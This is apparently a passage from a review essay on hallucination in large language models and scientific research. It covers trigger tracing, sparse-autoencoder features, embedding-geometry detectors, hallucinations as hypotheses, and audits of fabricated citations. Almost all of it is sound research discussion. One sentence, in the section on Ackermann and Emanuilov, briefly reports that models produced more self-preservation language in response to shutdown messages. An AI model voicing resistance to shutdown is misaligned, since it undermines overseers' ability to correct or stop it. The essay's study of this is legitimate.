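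Three of the seven tasks had yes-or-no or numerical answers, where a wrong answer can recur simply because few answers are possible. The remaining four provide a better test:

| Task | Llama-70B, traced words | Llama-70B, best other method | OLMo-7B, traced words | OLMo-7B, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing software packages | 47.5% | 34.0% | 39.7% | 33.5% |
| Scientific attribution | 30.1% | 14.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
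| Biographies | 29.0% | 4.9% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Questions with a false premise | 18.7% | 6.1% | 57.6% | 28.1% |

The traced words did better in every row, so particular parts of the prompt contribute to particular hallucinations. But in most cases the hallucination returned in no more than half of the new prompts, so the traced words rarely determine the output by themselves.

In one case, a user gave GPT-4o a link to a preprint and asked for a summary. The model described a different paper, *Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization*, a famous work on training neural networks. The search traced this error to fragments of the link, including some of its digits. GPT-4o named the same paper when those fragments were placed among random tokens or after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. The model had produced a famous title associated with similar links, though a researcher who saw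 only the original answer might think it had misread the preprint.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the associations come from the training data. Using OLMo's public corpus of about 400 million documents, they calculated the share of documents containing the trigger that also contained the hallucinated words. This share correlated with how often the trigger reproduced the hallucination, with a coefficient of 0.72, so a linear fit accounts for about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). That is a lot for such a crude count, but a correlation alone can't show that the documents caused the errors.

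They offer a reason why common associations would dominate. In a simplified model of training, the frequency of an association's subsequence limits the size of each correction to that association. Rare associations therefore receive weak corrections even when the model's predictions are badly wrong. This would fit with models inventing citations more often on some topics than on others.

### Signals inside the model

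The experiments above change a model's input text. Researchers can also change its internal state with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

Some features indicate whether the model has information about a named person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models. By artificially strengthening these features, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about entities it had facts about, or invent attributes for unknown entities that it would otherwise have declined to describe.

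Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. His familiar name apparently suppressed the refusal, and the model then gave a well-known title from the right field.

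This suggests that two processes contribute to a fabrication: the familiarity signal affects whether the model answers, and associations affect what the answer contains. For research proposals, the risk might then be highest for proteins or authors that appear often enough to trigger the familiarity signal but too rarely for the model to have learned the details. These experiments on people, films and similar entities did not test that prediction.

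In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied how pre-trained transformers respond to input with little or no information. Using sparse autoencoders, they found many meaningful concepts active in the models' intermediate layers even when the input was pure noise. By steering the models with these concepts, they confirmed that the concepts still had their usual effects. They also found that the pattern of active concepts reliably predicted hallucinations in the output.

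If internal activity predicts an error before the output appears, random token sampling can't be its only cause. The noise experiment also shows how a model could give a meaningful answer to a meaningless request, as when one explained the nonexistent "CCCC formulas". But it is easier to predict that a hallucination will occur than what it will contain. Most scientists also use commercial models whose internal activity they cannot inspect.

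### Geometric types of hallucination

Hallucinations with different causes might leave different traces in a model's embeddings. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) proposes three types. In centre-drift, a vague prompt leads to generic words near the middle of the embedding space. In wrong-well convergence, the model settles on a coherent cluster of meanings that doesn't fit the context. In a coverage gap, the prompt combines ideas that the training data never combined, and no cluster fits.

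The evidence for this proposal came from 11 older models, mostly relatives of BERT, a 2018 model designed for analysing text. Korun found that their word embeddings form clusters, which the theory requires, but the evidence didn't include any hallucinated text.

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, then tested the types on GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. He wrote 15 prompts to induce each type. For example, "It is" was meant to cause centre-drift, and "She picked up the bat and" was meant to cause wrong-well convergence. "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" was meant to cause a coverage gap. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun ran each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

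Most of the predicted signatures failed. Sorting the generated tokens by their word embeddings matched the intended type 29.5% of the time, below the 33% expected by chance. No measure reliably separated centre-drift from wrong-well convergence.

The signature that survived was the length, or norm, of the word embeddings produced by coverage-gap prompts. It was higher than for wrong-well prompts in all 20 runs, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 after correction for multiple comparisons. In the model's internal states, coverage-gap prompts gave the lowest norm in 19 runs, but the difference from centre-drift prompts was significant in only 4, even before correction.

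Even the surviving result may only show that unusual prompts lead to unusual vocabulary, because the coverage-gap prompts contained rare or made-up words, and rare words tend to have higher norms in GPT-2's embeddings. The repeated runs all used the same 45 prompts, so they cannot show whether new prompts would give the same result. Korun also didn't check whether the outputs were hallucinations, and a continuation of "It is" may not make a checkable claim.

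Korun's most useful finding may be that significant results were 4 to 16 times more common when he treated each of the roughly 900 tokens per type as a separate observation than when he treated each prompt as one. Tokens from the same passage depend on each other, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Other studies that find a pattern in hallucinated tokens could have the same problem.

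*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) instead compares the embeddings of complete questions and answers. These come from separate sentence encoders, so the method needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. On HaluEval, a benchmark with false answers written by ChatGPT, the question was closer to the true answer than to the false one in 88% to 97% of cases, where chance is 50%. For 212 false answers that one non-expert wrote from memory, the figure was 69% to 78%.

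In one of Marín's examples, a false answer about the gene-editing system CRISPR-Cas9 describes it as correcting protein folding instead of cutting DNA. His method detected such answers more easily because they used vocabulary from a neighbouring field. It did poorly when a false answer used the same vocabulary and structure as a true one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, his main measure scored 0.535, where 0.5 is chance.

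If fabrications in scientific hypotheses follow learned associations, many of them will use the right vocabulary for the field, and distance between embeddings will often fail to distinguish them from true statements.

### Can any error be made to look lawful?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the broadest claim of this kind in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, arguing that hallucination is built into the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer relates tokens only to other tokens and must always add another one. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they contend that people understand words through their own involvement in a world with time, moods and practical purposes. A person knows that Aristotle could not have learned from Galileo, who lived much later, but a model may link the two because both names appear in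 texts about astronomy.

Their premises don't establish that hallucination is unavoidable. A transformer must produce another token, but the tokens can say "I don't know", as Claude Opus 4.5's frequent abstentions showed. The direct evidence is seven outputs from GPT-4. Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested 12 models and found that a longer fictional history before a shutdown message increased self-preservation language in 10 of them, but this measures a style of response, not the rate of false statements.

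In one of the GPT-4 examples, the prompt puts a flashlight in a drawer and batteries on a shelf, and the model answers that the flashlight is on the shelf next to the batteries. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute this error to the strong association between flashlights and batteries. But they also attribute correct answers to statistical patterns in language, so their account would have fitted the correct answer too.

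The main objection to explaining fabrications by association is that a determined reader can find an association behind any error after seeing it, because a large training corpus links almost any two scientific terms somehow. For example, LLaMA 2's false answers about the protein STARD10 included several common protein functions. The association account fits all of them, but it would fit many other false answers equally well.

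The objection is much weaker against experiments that could have failed. Sun and colleagues tested their triggers in new prompts, and the interventions on known-entity features changed whether a model answered. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are even stronger in one respect, because $R$ counts a specific wrong answer the researchers identified in advance. Korun's predictions were also testable, and most of them failed.

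To run a comparable test for hypotheses, researchers would list the functions that most often appear near a protein's name in the training data. They would then ask a model for hypotheses about that protein and count how many of the invented functions were on the list. They would also need to count matches against a second list, of equally common functions that rarely appear near the protein's name, because a model might favour common functions regardless of the prompt. Open models such as OLMo would allow this test, but the training data of GPT-4o and most other leading models is not public.

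## The case that some hallucinations are usable hypotheses

Supporters of a third view argue that some hallucinations are hypotheses worth testing. They reason that if a model fills gaps by recombining real material, some of its combinations may be both new and true. Swanson also linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome by combining published findings that nobody had connected.

Early versions of the argument relied on analogy. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, compared factual hallucinations with Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which people at first dismissed as an error, and a model's departures from its instructions with Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. But Copernicus supported his theory with mathematical astronomy, and Fleming observed mould killing bacteria. The analogy also leaves out ideas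 that were rightly dismissed.

### Hypotheses for a laboratory that can afford to fail

Genesis is a "robot scientist" under construction, a laboratory system meant to form hypotheses about yeast, run the experiments and revise its model of the cell. In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) argue briefly for using language models in this system. A language model outputs the string that is most likely given its input and training data, and scientists can interpret such strings as hypotheses. They define a hallucination as a string that isn't a valid inference from the training data. Some hallucinations are wrong, but the validity of others is uncertain. They consider made-up references unacceptable in science, but think that hallucinations may be useful as "probable novel hypotheses whose validity may be objectively tested by laboratory experiments".

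Treating hallucinations as hypotheses makes most sense where experiments are cheap. The finished Genesis should run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. If 5% of its hypotheses were right, it would find about 50 correct ones a day, and the 950 failures would use little more than machine time. At the same success rate, a laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year would wait two years, on average, for one success.

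However, the argument uses "probable" in two senses, since text that is likely to follow a prompt is not necessarily likely to be true. *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction* also defends the use of hallucinations, but it treats them as low-prior hypotheses, meaning explanations with little initial chance of being right, which seems the safer assumption.

Tiukova and colleagues' software used logical abduction from a curated description of the yeast cell's reactions to propose 2,094 candidate improvements to a model of its metabolism. The study didn't test any hypotheses from a language model. Tests of a language model's own ideas, such as Abdel-Rehim and colleagues' drug pairs, are more relevant to the argument.

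### Bad at recall, good at prediction

Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, offer a reason a model's unsupported outputs might be better than guesses. A model mixes information from many noisy sources, which makes it worse at recalling what a particular paper found but may help it predict unpublished results.

Their benchmark, BrainBench, pairs the abstract of a neuroscience paper with a version in which an expert changed the result but kept the text coherent. A model's choice was the version whose wording it assigned the higher probability. Across 200 pairs, the models averaged about 81% correct, while 171 neuroscientists averaged about 63%. Guessing would give 50%. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures don't measure how well current systems perform.

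The result is good evidence that models learn patterns that help predict findings, but much weaker evidence that their hallucinations are useful, because no model had to propose anything. Choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than coming up with the right finding when thousands are possible. A model could do well on BrainBench and still be wrong about nearly every mechanism it suggested unprompted.

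### A common source for discoveries and errors

A more precise version of the view builds on Kalai and Vempala's theory that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that a discovery, like a hallucination, must be a statement the model hasn't seen. The original theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model has almost no chance of producing an unseen truth, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

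Uzunoglu and colleagues relax this assumption for a limited set of statements that they call the frontier. The training data makes these statements more plausible than arbitrary ones without settling whether they are true, and each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. Let $\gamma$ be the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the model generates each statement. Then

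$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected false statements on the frontier}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.25, the model makes one discovery for every three false statements. Staying closer to established science would improve the model's ratio, but its discoveries would be more incremental.

The theory also bounds how often discoveries occur. Let $\mu$ be the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and $\rho$ the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. For a well-calibrated model with plenty of training data, the expected probability of a discovery lies roughly between

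$$\alpha(1-\rho)\mu \quad \text{and} \quad \beta\mu$$

If $\mu = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.4$, for example, between 1.2% and 10% of outputs would be discoveries. These values are invented, and the researchers concede that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate.

They tested the theory by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on sets of 10,000 known materials. They varied the share of materials whose combination of elements appeared only once in the set. The models had to produce a material's exact formula from its elements, some target properties and a description of its crystal structure with the composition hidden. The test formulas first appeared in a database snapshot from September 2025, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. In a second task, the models proposed a single edit to a DNA sequence, meant to produce a specified pattern of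 activity in three cell types.

Exact matches became more common in both tasks and for both models as the once-only share rose. The trend persisted in a materials test that held the number of distinct element combinations at 5,000, so variety in the training set doesn't explain it. It disappeared when gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage materials data three or five times, which worsened its calibration, as the theory would predict. In a separate test on unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries.

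Because the researchers set the once-only share themselves, this is strong evidence that one property of the training data affects both. But the discoveries and the hallucinations were different outputs, and only a comparison with recorded answers could tell them apart. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the hallucinations themselves were of any use. (Some may have been, since a formula that differs from the recorded answer can still meet the requirements.)

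The theory also counts a failed proposal as a hallucination, even if the model presented it only as a hypothesis.

### Attempts to define the valuable kind

Chen and Wang define a valuable hallucination as a proposition that is "non-realistic" but "realizable". If $p$ is the set of propositions that hold in reality and $q$ the set of those that people could bring about, the valuable ones are

$$\neg p \cap q$$

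One of their examples is a design for a building that doesn't exist but that someone could construct. The definition suits inventions much better than claims about nature. Builders can make a building match a design, but if a model claims that a natural protein has a function it lacks, biologists can't make that claim true. For claims about nature, "realizable" would have to mean "possibly true", which covers almost any untested statement.

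Chen and Wang also tried to raise the proportion of valuable hallucinations. They asked the model Qwen2.5 450 questions from HalluQA, a benchmark designed to elicit false answers. One prompt contained only the question, while another also asked for reasoning, a confidence level and supporting information. The longer prompt reduced hallucinations from 124 to 101, but the number of valuable ones stayed at eight, so their share rose from 6.45% to 7.92% only because there were fewer worthless ones. The model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with the quality of its answers ($r = 0.009$), so it would not have helped anyone identify the valuable hallucinations.

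*Position: Reframing Hallucination* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a geometric way to distinguish valuable hallucinations from others. In this account, established knowledge occupies a lower-dimensional surface within a model's latent space, the high-dimensional space of its internal representations. The paper's hypothesis is that valuable hallucinations follow geodesics (shortest paths through a curved space) in the larger space and look like errors only when projected onto the surface, much as a plane's shortest route between two cities can look like a detour on a flat map.

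The paper calls factually inconsistent noise a Type I hallucination and a new but structurally coherent claim a Type II hallucination. It bases the distinction on information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space and measures the distances between them. It also proposes an Exploratory Signal-to-Noise Ratio to balance an output's novelty against its structural plausibility. Existing exact-match metrics would penalise both types, since neither reproduces a stored answer.

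However, novelty and coherence don't establish that a claim is true. Suppose one output claims that a protein activates a pathway and another claims that it inhibits the same pathway under the same conditions. Both claims may be new and fit the surrounding biology, but at most one is true. Marín's embedding measure had a similar limit, performing barely better than chance on common misconceptions.

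The position paper reports experiments in which discovery peaked at a critical level of instability, which it describes as a phase transition. Such a peak might help someone choose settings that produce varied but coherent ideas. The peak would show that those settings also produce more true ideas only if "discovery" meant success on an independent test, such as a laboratory result or a match with later science. Yan and colleagues (2026) tried the second kind of test in *Beyond Noise*.

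### Is this just generalisation under another name?

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings to separate "intelligent" hallucinations from "defective" ones. The team gave six models 100 open-ended tasks in ten scientific fields and collected 6,000 responses. Other language models rated the responses on five-point scales, and human annotators checked the classifications. An intelligent hallucination scores at least 4 for both originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. A defective one contains factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles and lacks innovation or practical use.

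The scoring rule for intelligent hallucinations doesn't require any part of the response to be false or unsupported, so an original proposal with sound reasoning and real references would qualify. This illustrates the main objection to the whole view, that it may relabel ordinary generalisation as hallucination. Any useful predictor goes beyond its data, as a weather model does when it forecasts tomorrow's rain, but nobody calls a correct forecast a hallucination. If every successful extrapolation counts as a hallucination, some hallucinations are useful by definition, but that doesn't show that an invented paper or gene function is useful.

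Yang and colleagues found that reducing defective hallucinations did not necessarily make the responses less innovative. That is welcome if it holds up, but it gives little support to the idea that good proposals depend on errors. The innovation scores are judgements of plausibility and promise, so they don't measure how many of the proposals would work.

### What "hallucinated" proteins show

Yang and colleagues cite "hallucinated" proteins as a precedent and attribute them to language models, but the work that made the term familiar used a different kind of network. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko and colleagues started with random amino acid sequences and used trRosetta, a network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The predicted structures were nearly featureless at first. A search program then repeatedly changed each sequence,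 favouring changes that made the predicted structure more sharply defined, until the network predicted a clear fold.

"Hallucination" here means an optimisation procedure, not a false statement presented as fact. To test the network's predictions, the researchers had bacteria produce 129 of the proteins. Of these, 27 stayed in a single stable form and gave optical measurements consistent with the predicted structures. The researchers determined the full structures of three, and all three closely matched the predictions. About four fifths of the proteins tested failed the first laboratory checks, even though the search was designed to find proteins that would fold.

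Evo, a language model trained on genomes instead of prose, is a closer precedent. Experiments confirmed that CRISPR-Cas complexes generated by Evo were functional, as Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*. But a laboratory can make and test a DNA sequence directly, whereas a chat model's explanation of a disease may not specify an experiment.

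Rathkopf attributes the reliability of two other scientific models, AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures) and GenCast (which forecasts weather), to the workflow around them. He points to training guided by scientific theory and to confidence measures that screen out likely errors. These limit the risk from hallucination. A free-form research proposal from a chat model usually comes with no comparable screening.

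### Does reducing hallucination reduce creativity?

If new ideas and hallucinations come from the same process, suppressing hallucinations might make a model less inventive. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this and tested three methods:

- In Chain of Verification (CoVe), the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
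- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) uses the fact that a model processes text in successive layers. It subtracts an earlier layer's token scores from the final layer's, which favours tokens that gain support in the later layers.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The researchers added the top three.

They used NeoCoder, a benchmark of 199 programming problems with a growing list of forbidden techniques, and CS4, which has 250 story prompts with up to 39 constraints. They distinguished convergent creativity, which means meeting the requirements well, from divergent creativity, which means producing different or unusual solutions. For code, the divergent score is the share of a program's techniques that don't appear in about 30 human solutions. A program with four techniques, one of them absent from the human solutions,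 scores 0.25. For stories, the divergent score depends on how rarely sequences of two to four words repeat.

The table shows approximate changes in divergent creativity relative to the unmodified model, averaged over three runs. For example, a 12.5% rise would take a score from 0.40 to 0.45.

| Task and model | CoVe | DoLa | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, LLaMA 1B | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% | −3% to +1.5% |
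| Code, LLaMA 8B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | as low as −5% |
| Code, Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | −0.5% to +1.5% |
| Code, Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −2.5% to +2.5% |
| Stories, LLaMA 1B | +5% to +8% | as low as −8% | not tested |
| Stories, LLaMA 8B | +5% to +8% | −3% to −2% | not tested |
| Stories, Mistral 7B | about +2% | −3% to −2% | not tested |

A larger model, LLaMA 70B, lost 1% or less on code with DoLa and gained at most about 3% with RAG. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method.

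CoVe tended to increase divergent creativity, perhaps because its checking questions lead a model to consider alternatives. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa reduced divergent creativity by subtracting the contribution of early layers, whose activity best predicted creative output. When they strengthened the layers most associated with creativity and weakened the least associated ones, divergent scores rose for LLaMA and Qwen-Coder without a loss in convergent creativity.

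These results count against a simple trade-off, but not decisively. The study reports no hallucination rates, so it can't show how much each method reduced hallucination on these tasks. With three runs, many of the changes may be too small to distinguish from noise. The code measure also rewards unusual techniques even in programs that don't work. The researchers acknowledge that programming and storytelling are only proxies for forming scientific hypotheses.

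### Keeping the claim without the invented evidence

Defenders of the view can accept most of these objections if they value only the untested claim. Suppose a model proposes that two drugs strengthen each other's effects, cites a trial that never took place and describes a pathway that nobody has observed. A scientist can ignore the fake citation and still test the drugs together. The scientist might also keep the pathway as a conjecture, as long as they don't treat it as a reason to believe the claim.

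Leaving the invented evidence in place does harm. A laboratory with room for ten experiments might reasonably prioritize a pair with a successful small trial over one with none, so a fictitious trial could displace a better candidate. Tiukova and colleagues make a similar distinction, accepting speculative hypotheses but rejecting false references.

Removing the evidence also removes much of what made the proposal persuasive. A hundred drugs form 4,950 possible pairs, and without a genuine rationale, the model's suggestion is just one of them. It deserves priority only if the pairs a model picks succeed more often than random pairs.

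## Which inputs produce more fabrications?

All three views accept that some prompts produce more fabrications than others. If fabrications are arbitrary, the prompt can predict only how often they occur, but if learned associations cause them, it should also help to predict their content.

Citations are the best test of both predictions, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. Most of the evidence below therefore concerns citations and the rest concerns medical cases, so none of it comes from asking models to propose hypotheses.

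### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for nonexistent references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They checked only whether a work with the cited title exists.

1. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases of academic literature, which matched 95.1% of the references.
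2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, in case the software had garbled them, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited the same title.

A reference that fails all four steps may still be real, because the journal may be obscure or the entry garbled. These problems predate chatbots, so Zhao and colleagues treated the fairly stable unmatched rate up to late 2022 as the rate of false alarms and counted only the excess as hallucination. For example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimated hallucination rate for 2025 would be 0.4%. The method can't identify which of the unmatched references are hallucinated.

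| Source of papers | References checked | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Last author's earlier papers, relative to matched papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 63% fewer |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 27% fewer |

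The last column compares papers that contain unmatched references with papers from the same field and period. The rates rose most steeply from mid-2024. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

This is probably an underestimate. The title check ignores errors in authors or journals. Step 4 also accepts any invented title that several papers have already cited, so the audit is most likely to miss the fabrications that recur most often.

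The invented references were spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models supply a mix of real and invented references, and that authors adopt some of them without checking each one.

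#### Why the audit can't identify risky prompts

Rates were markedly higher in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields. It would be easy to conclude that models invent more when someone asks about those fields, but the rate in published papers depends on at least three quantities:

$$\text{hallucinated share} = u \times f \times m$$

Here $u$ is the share of references that came from a model, $f$ is the share of those that the model invented, and $m$ is the share of inventions that the authors failed to catch. Suppose one field has $u = 10\%$, $f = 10\%$ and $m = 50\%$, and another has $u = 2\%$, $f = 50\%$ and $m = 50\%$. The rate is 0.5% in both fields, although a reference from a model is five times as likely to be invented in the second.

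Only $f$ is relevant to whether the input predicts the error, and the audit can't isolate it because nobody knows which prompts the authors used. But $u$ probably matters a lot, since the hallucination rate across arXiv subfields correlated with the estimated use of language models in writing ($r = 0.441$, or about 19% of the variation). Small teams and inexperienced authors also had higher rates, perhaps because they use models more, check less, or both.

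The models used for the papers are also unknown. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%. Differences between fields may partly reflect which model people in each field could afford.

#### Famous names on invented papers

Zhao and colleagues' data is more informative about the content of fabrications. Authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher, but those who did match one had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in real references from the same month and field.

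They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to about 91%. Zhao and colleagues call this finding suggestive. It may not be separate from the first finding, since the most cited researchers in many fields are disproportionately men.

Real references are a sensible baseline for invented ones. If models chose author names in proportion to how often papers in the field cite them, invented references would lean no further towards prominent people than real ones do. The association account predicts the extra lean, which resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rare one.

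Two problems weaken this reading. An invented paper under a famous name may look more trustworthy, so authors may be less likely to delete it, and the audit covers only the references they left in. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. Models may recommend famous people's work whether or not it exists, or the papers' authors may have preferred famous names to begin with.

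### Little-studied topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews in June 2025, two on each of three psychiatric disorders. The disorders ranged from major depressive disorder, which is widely studied, to body dysmorphic disorder, which is much less studied. For each disorder, one prompt asked for a general overview and the other for a specialised review of digital treatments. The prompts were otherwise worded the same, and each asked for at least 20 citations.

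The researchers searched several databases for each of the 176 citations and found that GPT-4o had invented 35 of them, or 19.9%.

| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Invented, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

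If the topic made no difference, each disorder would have a fabrication rate near 20%, and differences as large as those in the last column would have a probability of about 0.001 (chi-square test). Specialised prompts had a higher rate than general ones overall (24% against 17%), but chance could easily explain that difference, and general prompts had the higher rate for body dysmorphic disorder.

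The test for topics is weakened by treating the 176 citations as independent. They came from only six outputs, because GPT-4o answered each prompt only once, and a model that has just invented one reference may be more likely to invent the next. With about 29 citations per review, a correlation of only 0.05 between citations in the same review would make the result non-significant under a standard correction. The correction divides the test statistic, 13.7, by $1 + 28.3 \times 0.05$, which gives 5.7, below the threshold of 6.0. Korun's experiments had the same problem because they treated tokens from the same passage as independent.

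The request for 20 citations is another possible cause. By Linardon and colleagues' count, researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder. A model that must supply 20 references on binge eating disorder can run out of real trials even if it can cite every one correctly. The 46% rate might reflect the size of the literature, how often that literature appears in the training data, or the required number of citations, and six reviews can't separate these explanations. An experiment that asked for "up to 20" citations and ran each prompt many times could help separate them.

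The rate of errors in real citations, such as a wrong year or page number, also varied by topic. Only 29% of the real citations on body dysmorphic disorder were fully accurate, compared with 64% of those on depression.

### Little-cited papers

Topics differ in many ways at once, so several researchers have looked at individual papers instead. They use a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often the training data mentions it.

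Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 records it produced, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 described papers that don't exist. Niimi then compared the embedding of each real paper's record with that of the model's version. The similarity rose with the number of citations, $c$, roughly as

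$$\text{similarity} = 0.129 + 0.088 \ln c$$

A tenfold increase in citations went with a rise of about 0.20 in similarity, and the fitted line accounted for 56% of the variation. A record can score 0.8 and still contain serious errors, as one did that had invented co-authors and the wrong journal and page numbers.

Niimi also reports a threshold of about 1,250 citations beyond which the model reproduces records almost word for word. This claim is too strong, because the figure is only the lowest citation count among the near-perfect records, and some records above it were still wrong. For example, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal, year and final author for a paper with more than 12,000 citations. The fitted line also predicts a similarity of only about 0.76 at 1,250 citations.

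The comparison by citation count is also biased, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations. Records above the median citation count scored much higher for accuracy than those below it, but the reported averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented papers were in the low-citation group. They would have lowered that group's score even if citation count made no difference to accuracy for real papers.

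The errors had a pattern. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals, while the accuracy of the year hardly depended on citations. Niimi suggests that the model outputs a year when the topic was popular. In one record, the author list came from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, but the title included a phrase typical of survey articles. Niimi describes this as interference between similar records, which is close to what the association account predicts.

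However, GPT-4.1 chose which papers to recommend, so the citation count in this experiment is a property of the output. It can't show directly that one input is riskier than another.

#### Fixing the paper in advance

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, avoided this problem by choosing the papers themselves. They sampled 9,108 papers from eight fields, with up to 100 from each field in each of 13 bands of citation counts. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each paper and asked for its authors. Their error rate is

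$$\frac{H + U}{M + H + U}$$

where $M$ is the number of authors the model got right, $H$ the number it invented and $U$ the number it left out. If a paper is by Chen, Diaz and Evans and the model answers "Chen and Fox", then $M = 1$, $H = 1$ and $U = 2$, so the error rate is 3/4.

For papers with no more than two citations, the error rate exceeded 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors tended to fall as citations rose in all 24 combinations of field and model, with correlations ranging from −0.23 to −0.55.

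Zhong and colleagues found that each doubling of the citation count still cut the odds of an error by 34% to 36% after they adjusted for field, year, number of authors and title length. If the odds were 3 to 1 (an error rate of 75%), one doubling would lower them to about 1.95 to 1 (66%). Rewording the prompt in an emotional or authoritative tone did not detectably change the pattern for DeepSeek-R1, the only model they tested this way. Highly cited papers also appeared more often in two open training corpora, which supports using citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data.

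This is the strongest evidence so far that the input predicts the rate of fabrication. But the prompt inflated the rates by requiring names and giving models no option to abstain. Models also padded short lists, evidently because the prompt asked for a list. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

All three models made the fewest errors in computer science and physics, yet the audit found that computer science was among the fields with the most hallucinated references in published papers. Naming an author is a different task from suggesting a reference, but the contrast suggests that heavy use of models explains more of the audit's differences between fields than gaps in what models know about computing.

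#### Missing or merely hard to recall?

Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four possible author lists for each paper, one of them correct. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, it scored 79 for papers with at most two citations, even though it almost never named their authors unaided. If these errors came from gaps in the training data, as in Kalai and colleagues' theory, the score for such obscure papers should have been close to 0.

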